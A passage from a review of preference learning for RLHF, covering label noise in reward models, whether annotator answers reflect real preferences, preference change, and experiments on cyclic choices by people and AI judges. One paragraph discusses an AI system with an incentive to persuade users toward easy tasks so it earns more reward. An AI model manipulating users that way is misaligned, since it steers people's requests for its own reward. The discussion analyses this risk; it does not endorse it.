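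Wu then tested how much unreliable labels harm reward models by swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the same dataset before training. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy on clean test data fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

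Random errors in a minority of labels should weaken a majority preference without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 30% of the labels are swapped, A still wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, though the Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Errors on close pairs are more harmful. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If people construct their preferences mainly when two replies are hard to separate, the resulting errors will fall on close pairs, where they do more harm.

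Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt, and used the model trained on clean labels to grade their picks. The benefit of choosing replies this way shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. But even the model trained on those labels gave its own picks higher scores as it had more replies to choose from. A developer who looked only at these scores would think the chatbot was improving.

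Wu's participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation records that first choice, so these results don't mean that 91% of real labels are wrong.

### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

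| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer depends on what comes to mind at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
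| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They worry that standard noise models treat such a preference the same way as a random choice by someone with no view, or a habit of picking whichever reply comes first.

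This concession makes constructed preferences look much like a mixture of rankings. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The annotator may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The choice probabilities are about the same whether the annotator already had both criteria in mind or the question brought them up.

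The contexts that developers sample affect the preference they record. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time with one wording and 60% with another. Developers will record a 75% preference for A if they use the two wordings equally often, but 87% if they use the first wording for nine questions out of ten. On the constructed-preference view, neither figure is the person's true preference.

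Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they had selected these cases for being inconsistent. Across all 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs.

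In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. When two prompts had the same meaning, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 15 or less in 71%.

The more consistent annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, since an annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ratings may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF, because someone who can't decide whether a reply deserves 50 or 80 may still be sure it is better than another. Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably have stable preferences when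 one reply is clearly better.

### Training people to fit the model

If the way people are asked shapes their answers, developers could ask in a way that produces the kind of preferences their algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple delivery game. Players learned how many points each outcome was worth, then compared short paths that a van could take.

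The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules for comparing paths. Under the first, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the second, they prefer the path that reflects better decisions, given what the van could still earn. The rules give different results when, for example, the van picks up a coin on one path but that path leads away from the destination.

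They tested three interventions: showing the relevant calculation beside each path, training people to follow the rule, and rewording the question. For the points rule, the new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For the decisions rule, it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, without and with the intervention.

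| Intervention | Points rule | Decisions rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the calculation | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the calculation is only a proof of concept, because developers don't normally know the values they are trying to learn. The other two methods are practical, but those experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. Training in the points rule carried over to a new game, where agreement rose from 60% to 86%, but training in the decisions rule did not, perhaps because people found the calculation tiring. A program that learned from the influenced choices usually recovered a better reward function for the game.

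Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their values without changing those values. This is plausible for the game, because the researchers told everyone what each outcome was worth, but less plausible for chatbot replies. If annotators have no settled view of how much warmth should count against accuracy, they may form one when trained to follow a rule.

People may also follow a rule they don't believe in. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in the points rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for the decisions rule. A learner that treated their answers as their own preferences would partly learn the researchers' instructions.

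Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options to a patient inevitably helps to form the patient's preference. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors should do this consciously but without dominating the patient. Developers might similarly explain to annotators which rule a question favours and let them reject it. If developers instead teach annotators to add up fixed scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth, cycles will mostly disappear from the data, but developers should not infer much from this about what people preferred before the training.

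### Preferences that change over time

Even a well-formed preference may not last. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences change with age, hunger, stress and the approach of a deadline. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak, so a learner's questions can strengthen the preferences they are supposed to measure.

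If someone's ranking changes between questions, their answers can form a cycle, just as they can when the situation changes. Recording the time of each answer would help solve this problem.

Changes that the system itself causes are harder to deal with. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that a system that adds up its rewards across different requests has a reason to influence which requests it gets. If it can earn 9 points for an easy task and only 6 for a hard one, it does better by persuading the user to ask for easy tasks. They suggest designing systems that treat outcomes under different sequences of requests as incomparable, so that the system has no reason to favour one sequence over another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

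Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI systems change people's preferences instead of just satisfying the preferences people have now. A change would be acceptable if people endorse it on reflection, it rests on accurate beliefs and it doesn't result from manipulation. These conditions are sensible but hard to check, because a persuasive system could also influence what people endorse on reflection.

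### Norms and reasons as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People prefer things for reasons, which a record of their choices leaves out. Someone may prefer reply A because it is honest or because it is short, and these reasons have different implications for the next reply. People may also be unable to rank two options, such as staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

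They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good assistant would still take a user's preferences into account, but they would no longer determine everything it does. This would help when preferences change, since the assistant's standards would not have to change with them.

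A defender of preference learning can reply that developers still have to compare policies, because a chatbot must give one reply or another and norms conflict. If a good assistant should be accurate, brief and warm, someone has to decide which of replies A, B and C best meets that standard. If they compare the replies one pair at a time, their judgments can form the same cycle, this time as a disagreement about norms.

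Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They think a single score can work well for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one criterion against another. They also say any replacement must be compact enough to guide action in new situations, which a long list of separate comparisons is not.

But developers can choose a policy without ranking every possible policy. Norms might rule out dishonest or dangerous replies and leave several acceptable ones. The chatbot could then give any of these, or ask the user what they need, without anyone claiming that people prefer one to the others.

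## Do individual cycles remain once noise is allowed for?

A person may answer the same question differently on different days, either because they form preferences on the spot or because they have a fixed ranking but make mistakes. One cyclic set of answers is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences are cyclic. To test for this, researchers ask each person the same questions many times and check whether errors or changes of mind could explain the result. They have disagreed about whether individuals have cyclic preferences for more than fifty years, often about choices among the same five lotteries.

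### Tversky's eight students

Tversky started with 18 students. In a pretest, each chose three times between every neighbouring pair of his lotteries a to e, and three times between a and e. He kept the eight who usually took the higher prize when the lotteries were neighbours but the better chance of winning when they compared a with e. Those eight then chose 20 times between the lotteries in each of the ten possible pairs, over five weekly sessions. After each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

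The first of the eight subjects chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky concluded that five of the eight subjects violated it by more than chance would explain.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when someone's choices violate them, the closest permitted probabilities lie on the boundary of the permitted region, where the standard test gives the wrong error rate. Using a valid but conservative test, they found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

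Ranyard and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a more accurate test and found three significant violations. Analyses of the same choices have therefore produced counts of five, one and three. These counts do not show how common cycles are, because Tversky did not run the main experiment on the ten students he had screened out.

### What a mixture of rankings allows

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong thing to test. They describe a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer of two places. Over the three days, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She has a sensible ranking every day, and her choices form a Condorcet cycle only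 when the student combines the days.

A better test for a mixture of rankings is the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The same 200% limit applies to majorities in a group, and the adviser reaches it exactly. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test, because for any set of choice probabilities that satisfies all of them, some mixture of rankings produces it. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

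Another adviser in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more orderly. In such a mixture, B would rank above A, and C above B, at most 10% of the time each, so A would have to rank above C at least 80% of the time.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
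|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | broken | met |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | met | broken |
| Tversky's first student (lotteries a, c, e) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 2.15 | broken | broken |

Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a clearly significant violation in only one of them and a borderline one in another. The first student broke six of the 20 inequalities, but chance could easily explain this. With 20 choices per pair, the sum of 2.15 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is less than one standard error above the limit.

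Counting cycles is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose someone prefers higher numbers to lower ones among the numbers 0 to 101, but reverses one pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates a single three-number cycle, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100 of them, one through each number in between.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran an experiment on 18 students, without screening them. Each student made 818 choices, which were between updated versions of Tversky's lotteries, between cash lotteries with equal average payouts, or between chances to win prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Only one student broke the triangle inequalities significantly, in both sets of cash lotteries. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level.

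This is good evidence that strong cycles are uncommon, but weaker evidence that cycles don't exist. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, many of which would have been far more extreme than Tversky expected. The first student's results show that the test can easily miss a moderate cycle.

### The case reopens

A significance test can fail to reject a hypothesis just because there is too little data. In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober instead used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They compared each form of transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities.

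Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in six of Tversky's eight students, and against a mixture of rankings in three. Across Tversky's experiment and four replications, Bayes factors give strong evidence against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter of the participants.

The two methods disagree sharply about the first student. The significance test did not reject a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34), but the Bayes factor was about ten to one against it. The significance test uses only the best-fitting mixture, while the Bayes factor averages over every set of probabilities that mixtures allow, and most of those predict this student's choices badly. The answer therefore depends partly on how plausible one finds the few mixtures that fit, which can't be determined from the choices themselves.

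### Separating errors from stable patterns

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects to both kinds of transitivity test because they use only the overall share of choices for each pair. He imagines two people who compare A, B and C in 100 separate rounds.

| Answers within one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 rounds | 0 |
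| Ranking C, A, B | 33 rounds | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 rounds | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 rounds |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 rounds |

Although the first person always has a ranking and the second never does, both choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Only the totals survive from Tversky's experiment, so we can no longer tell which person his students resembled.

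Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one fixed set of true preferences during a round, which may or may not be cyclic, and makes independent errors when reporting them. Each pair of options has its own error rate e, which must be below one half. To estimate it, researchers ask the same question twice in the same round. Whatever the person prefers, the probability of giving two different answers is

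2e(1 − e)

If someone changes their answer to a repeated question 18% of the time, for example, the error rate e is 10%. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers X to Y, they choose X both times with probability p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e². The first term covers people who prefer X and make no errors, and the second covers people who prefer Y and make two errors.

Similar equations give the probability of each of the eight possible sets of answers about three options. Researchers can then estimate how often each set reflects the person's true preferences. At a 10% error rate on every pair, a person with a fixed ranking produces a cycle in 9% of rounds, so a fixed ranking with that error rate can't explain cycles in 40% of rounds.

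In another of Birnbaum's invented datasets, the choices satisfy the triangle inequality, but fitting the true-and-error model reveals a cycle. The best model without true cycles fits the 200 rounds very badly. A model in which the person has a true cycle 66% of the time and a ranking otherwise fits them almost perfectly.

The triangle inequality can also fail when preferences are transitive. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but makes errors 5% of the time on each of those pairs and 25% of the time on X against Z. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which is above the limit of 2. Because people do make errors, a violation doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings, only a mixture reported without error.

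The true-and-error model can detect errors only when people contradict themselves, so it counts a mistake that someone repeats every time as a true preference.

### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, thought that earlier experiments had found few cycles because they used the wrong lotteries. They took their inspiration from a mathematical puzzle, which they illustrate with three investment portfolios:

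- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A does better than B two thirds of the time, and B does better than C two thirds of the time, but C does better than A five ninths of the time. A broker who earns a bonus for beating a single rival should therefore pick A against B, B against C, and C against A. These choices form a cycle even though none of them is a mistake.

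Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three lotteries along these lines and had 100 students compare every pair in each set twice, with another task in between. The most successful set contained these lotteries, in which each amount has a one-in-three chance:

| Lottery | Possible prizes | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

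In this set, 59% of the students gave cyclic answers the first time and 60% the second time. The most common answers were Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. This is the opposite of the cycle that comes from picking the likelier winner. The puzzle therefore helped to find lotteries that produce cyclic answers, but it doesn't explain the students' choices.

Butler and Pogrebna write that random errors around a fixed ranking can't produce cycles more than 25% of the time, but that limit depends on how the errors work. If people always follow their ranking on two pairs and guess on the third, they produce a cycle half the time. If they instead draw a new ranking at random for each choice, they produce one at most a third of the time. A rate of 60% is above both figures, though a sample of only 100 students is not very strong evidence that the true rate exceeds 50%.

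The results from the other ten sets were much less striking, with 4% to 35% of students giving cyclic answers in each round. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Birnbaum later reanalysed the experiment and argued that a mixture of rankings combined with errors could explain the patterns.

The repeated answers give some support to each side. In the most successful set, 34% of students cycled both times, compared with about 35% expected if the two rounds were unrelated. So this set provides no sign of a stable group of people with cyclic preferences, although nearly everyone may have had a tendency to cycle. In the other ten sets, the share of students who cycled both times was 1.5 to 3 times what it would be if the rounds were unrelated. Some students were evidently more prone to cycles than others, but either cyclic preferences or carelessness could explain this.

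A low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have a ranking either, as the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Uzi Segal have warned. Suppose someone compares each pair of portfolios by imagining one possible payout from each and choosing the portfolio with the higher payout. This person has no fixed ranking, but they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A only 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 of the time, or about 25%, and the opposite cycle another 5% of the time. The other 70% of the time, their three choices will look transitive.

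### Using response times

People decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they strongly prefer one option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to distinguish preferences from noise. If cycles came from noise, they should usually include at least one slow, difficult choice.

Their method assumes that each time a person compares X with Y, they feel some strength of preference, which is their true preference v(X, Y) plus noise that averages zero. If the total is positive they choose X, and if it is negative they choose Y. The stronger the feeling in either direction, the faster they answer. The data then reveal that the person prefers X if, for every time limit t,

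P(X over Y) × F_X(t) ≥ P(Y over X) × F_Y(t)

with a strict inequality for at least one limit. F_X(t) is the share of X choices that the person made within t seconds, and F_Y(t) is the same for Y. In other words, however short the time limit, the answers given within it favour X or are evenly split.

In the proof, answers given within a time limit are those in which the feeling was stronger than some level s. If X leads at every time limit, then for every s, feelings stronger than s favour X at least as often as they favour Y. The average feeling therefore favours X. Since the noise averages zero, the average feeling is the true preference.

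The method also rules out a mixture of rankings as the cause of any cycle it reveals. If a person's scores for the options change from moment to moment, their average strength of preference for X over Y is X's average score minus Y's, and differences between average scores can't form a cycle.

Two participants in a 2010 experiment by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues show what response times add. The experiment's lotteries ranged from y1, a 29% chance of $500, to y5, a 41% chance of $400.

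| | Choices | Sum | Revealed cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 26 | y1 over y2 55%, y2 over y3 80%, y3 over y1 60% | 1.95 | No |
| Subject 27 | y5 over y4 65%, y4 over y3 90%, y3 over y5 60% | 2.15 | Yes |

Both subjects violate weak stochastic transitivity. Subject 26 chose y3 over y1 more often overall but chose y1 more often at some time limits, so it is unclear which of the two this person preferred. In all three pairs, subject 27 chose the same lottery more often at every time limit. This cycle is the reverse of the one Tversky predicted, because subject 27 favoured the better chance of winning when the lotteries were adjacent and the higher prize when they were further apart.

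Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to Kalenscher's experiment and to a larger one by Davis-Stober and colleagues. They checked every sequence of options that returns to its start, called a loop, and counted a loop as revealed if the data revealed the preference in each of its pairs. The percentages are averages across people.

| | Davis-Stober experiment | Kalenscher experiment |
|---|---|---|
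| People | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Loops with every preference revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Revealed loops that were intransitive | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The shares in the last row, a fifth and a seventh, are of revealed loops only, meaning those for which the method was conclusive. In the larger experiment, the method was inconclusive for nearly four fifths of the loops and confirmed an intransitive preference in only about 4% of all loops. In Kalenscher's experiment, the intransitive share of revealed loops ranged from zero to half across individuals.

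Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present the strongest evidence so far that noise is not the whole explanation, but they go too far in calling it conclusive. Their theorem applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, and an experiment provides only a limited sample of both. For example, subject 27 chose y3 over y5 in 12 of 20 trials. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick y3 at least that often about a quarter of the time. The response times provide more information, but they come from the same 20 answers.

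The method also requires that how quickly someone answers depend only on how strongly they feel. If someone sometimes judges by the prize, which they can read at a glance, and sometimes by the average payout, which takes longer to work out, a fast answer might reflect an easy criterion instead of a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address lapses of attention, which usually make answers slower, and they found no more violations in the second half of a session than in the first. But a mistake that someone makes quickly and confidently every time would still look like a preference.

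### Which kind of cycle fits best

If some people have cyclic preferences, a specific model of how they choose should predict their choices better than a score for each option. Ranyard and colleagues tested their simplified additive difference model, in which preferences change gradually, and their threshold model on data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. In both models, the log-odds of choosing the higher prize depend only on how many steps apart the lotteries are.

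The table shows how often Tversky's first student chose the lottery with the higher prize, with each model's best fit.

| Steps apart | Student's choices | Gradual model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

This student seems to have given the chance of winning more weight as the gap grew, but still some weight when the gap was small. Ranyard and colleagues found that the gradual model also did better than the threshold model for most other people with cyclic choices. Among the 41 people for whom there was strong evidence for a model that breaks weak stochastic transitivity, the gradual model did clearly better for 31 and clearly worse for four.

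Tversky and Kahneman later explained the cycles as a side effect of people simplifying lotteries before evaluating each one separately. Gradual change suggests instead that people compare the lotteries directly and weigh the differences. However, the size of the gradual model's lead depends on the statistical assumptions. Under a different starting assumption about the threshold model's probabilities, the number of people the threshold model described best, including those without cycles, rose from 11 to 23, compared with 34 for the gradual model.

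Three of the five experiments did not select people in advance for showing cycles. In those three, a model that breaks both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality had the most support for 19 of 77 people, or about a quarter. For another 12, the best-supported model broke only weak stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings could also account for their choices.

The cycles were also partly predictable, which they would not be if they came from independent random errors. For two of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in a second set of lotteries, or under time pressure, to predict who would have cycles in the main task. A cyclic model had strong support for 10 of the 16 people they predicted would have cycles, and for 5 of the other 31.

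Ranyard and colleagues tailored their cyclic models to these lotteries, while the transitive models they compared them with were mostly very general. Their test of weak stochastic transitivity does cover a fixed ranking with a different error rate for each pair, as long as every error rate is below one half. With higher error rates on some pairs, a fixed ranking could produce the same majority cycles, but we would still need to explain why the choices change so smoothly with distance. Ranyard and colleagues did not test a mixture of rankings combined with errors, which is how Birnbaum explained Butler and Pogrebna's results.

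### Beyond designed lotteries

Most of this evidence comes from lotteries that researchers designed to provoke cycles. Tversky's lotteries differ on only two attributes, in equal steps, and a gain on one always comes with a loss on the other. Choices between jobs or meals rarely have this structure. One option is often clearly better, which makes a cycle less likely. The figure of about a quarter of people is therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur elsewhere. Even among lotteries, the rate ranged from 4% to 60% in a single experiment by Butler and Pogrebna.

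The way researchers present the options also affects how consistent people's choices are. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations of transitivity using the analysis Regenwetter and colleagues had recommended. People were much more consistent when the display made it easy to evaluate each option as a whole. In four experiments on everyday products described in *Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity*, people likewise made more transitive choices after thinking of three individuals who would like each product than after thinking of three of its features.

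Missing information can make cycles more likely in ordinary shopping. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* shows that buyers give extra weight to attributes listed for every option they are considering. Suppose one flat's advert lists the rent and commute, a second lists the commute and kitchen size, and a third lists the kitchen size and rent. Each pair of adverts shares only one attribute, which is different for each pair. A buyer who relies on the shared attribute could easily prefer the first flat to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

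The lottery experiments therefore support a limited conclusion about other choices. Some people probably have cyclic preferences that noise can't explain, and such cycles are most likely when people compare options attribute by attribute and no option is clearly best. Researchers have to measure how often those conditions hold separately for each kind of real choice.

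## What the comparison data used to train language models shows

Developers and researchers have collected millions of comparisons between pieces of text, but most of this data can't be used to detect cycles. In the data that can, cycles may appear in one person's answers, in the pooled answers of many people, or in the answers of an AI judge, a language model that labels comparisons in place of a person. The rate of cycles in one of these sources is a poor predictor of the rate in the others.

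### Why human labels rarely contain cycles

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes several widely used datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 pairs of replies, and HelpSteer2 has 10,000 prompts with two replies each. A cycle needs at least three replies to the same prompt, so HelpSteer2 can't contain one.

UltraFeedback has four replies to each of its 64,000 prompts, which is enough for preferences to form a cycle, but its labels are ratings from GPT-4 rather than human comparisons. Developers have turned these ratings into comparisons by averaging each reply's four ratings and pairing the best reply with a random one of the other three. The resulting comparisons can't form a cycle because each reply has a single average.

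In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. They measured cycles in the choices of three AI judges but not in the human labels. Most of the dataset comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where they counted one answer as preferred to another if it was posted later but had a higher vote score. Because each answer has a single score, these labels could not form a cycle even if every voter had cyclic preferences, so measuring cycles in them would reveal little about the voters' preferences.

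Pooled human preferences are easier to check for transitivity when people rank the same few options. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked a selected part of a survey in which people ranked types of sushi. None of the triples contained a majority cycle, but only 69% met a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. The legislative districts also had no majority cycles but many violations of the strong condition. Both results suggest that pooled preferences can fit Bradley-Terry badly without containing cycles, though neither involves chatbot replies. The sushi survey also can't show whether any individual's preferences were cyclic, because each person had to give a ranking.

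### How often AI judges produce cycles

Jahan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash, all of which are now old. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority answer counted. The share of triples with a cycle ranged from 4.7% to 15.3%.

A judge who has one ranking and errs independently on each comparison with probability e is expected to produce a cycle in e(1 − e) of all triples. The researchers call some triples "not testable", such as those where B beats both A and C, because the third comparison can't complete a cycle. They don't state whether their percentages exclude these triples. If the percentages do exclude them, and the three answers are in random order, the expected cycle rate is 3x/(1 + 2x), where x is e(1 − e). The table shows the error rate that would explain each result with and without the exclusion.

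| Judge | Cycle rate | Error rate needed, all triples | Error rate needed, testable triples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 18.9% | 6.0% |

Fairly ordinary error rates could therefore produce all of these cycles. However, a judge may make the same mistake each time. The errors are probably not random, because the researchers used the least random setting and took the majority of three answers.

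One possible cause of the cycles is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A. A judge that saw the answers in that order and always picked the first would produce a cycle. GPT-4o had the fewest cycles, and its accuracy also changed least when the researchers swapped the answers' positions. But it agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, compared with 68% for the other two judges, so a judge can be much more consistent without being much more accurate.

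In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. They counted any case in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, which could include ties. They varied the order of the replies to reduce position effects. If each sample is one triple, independent errors in about 12% and 8% of comparisons would be enough to explain these figures. They also mention HelpSteer2 but report no rate for it.

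The same judges' preference between two replies sometimes depended on which other reply was in the list. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced the third of three replies, the smaller model reversed its order of the first two in 10.5% of cases and the larger model in 7.1%. When the replaced reply came first in the list, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. It is hard to tell how much of this is a real context effect without knowing how often the judges would reverse their order if shown the same three replies again.

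In another test, the researchers took the reply an AI judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the replies side by side, but in only 9% when it scored each reply separately. For AI judges, at least, this fits Tversky's suggestion that side-by-side comparison gives more weight to individual differences between options.

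Cycles also affect how developers rank chatbots. Xu and colleagues showed in 2025 that intransitive AI judges can make a ranking depend on the baseline, the chatbot that all the others are compared with, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With A as the baseline, C ranks first and B last, but with B as the baseline, A ranks first and C last.

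### Can several rankings explain a model's choices?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a language model's inconsistent choices could come from a single noisy ranking. They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- choosing the city with the larger population
- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

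Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

If each item has a fixed score and every choice adds independent noise from the same distribution, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this condition, averaged over all triples. They then estimated how large the shortfall would be under a single ranking, adapting a method from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). They fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' average win rates, requiring only that a larger difference never make the stronger item less likely to win. They then generated 1,000 simulated datasets from the curve.

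The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, including when the researchers analysed each version of the instructions and each order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B produced a full cycle, choosing to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

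Chawla and colleagues' test rejects a ranking in which the difference between two items' average win rates determines how often one beats the other. This does not establish their broader conclusion that no single ranking can explain the choices, because a single ranking would also fail the test if some pairs were unusually easy to compare, such as a trip to Paris with and without a one-dollar discount. The test also uses average win rates to approximate the hidden scores, which could make it reject too often.

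The researchers propose that each choice follows one of several rankings. Their mixture Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking k, rₖ gives the scores in that ranking, and σ is the logistic function. The term αₖ is the chance, under the model, that a choice is random instead of based on the scores. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised the shares as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking accounts for every choice and 3 if three rankings account for a third each.

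| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Pooled human votes | 2.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The exact numbers may be imprecise. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and two results in the table are close to the limit of five. The fits for DeepSeek and OLMo on jokes also failed the researchers' convergence checks.

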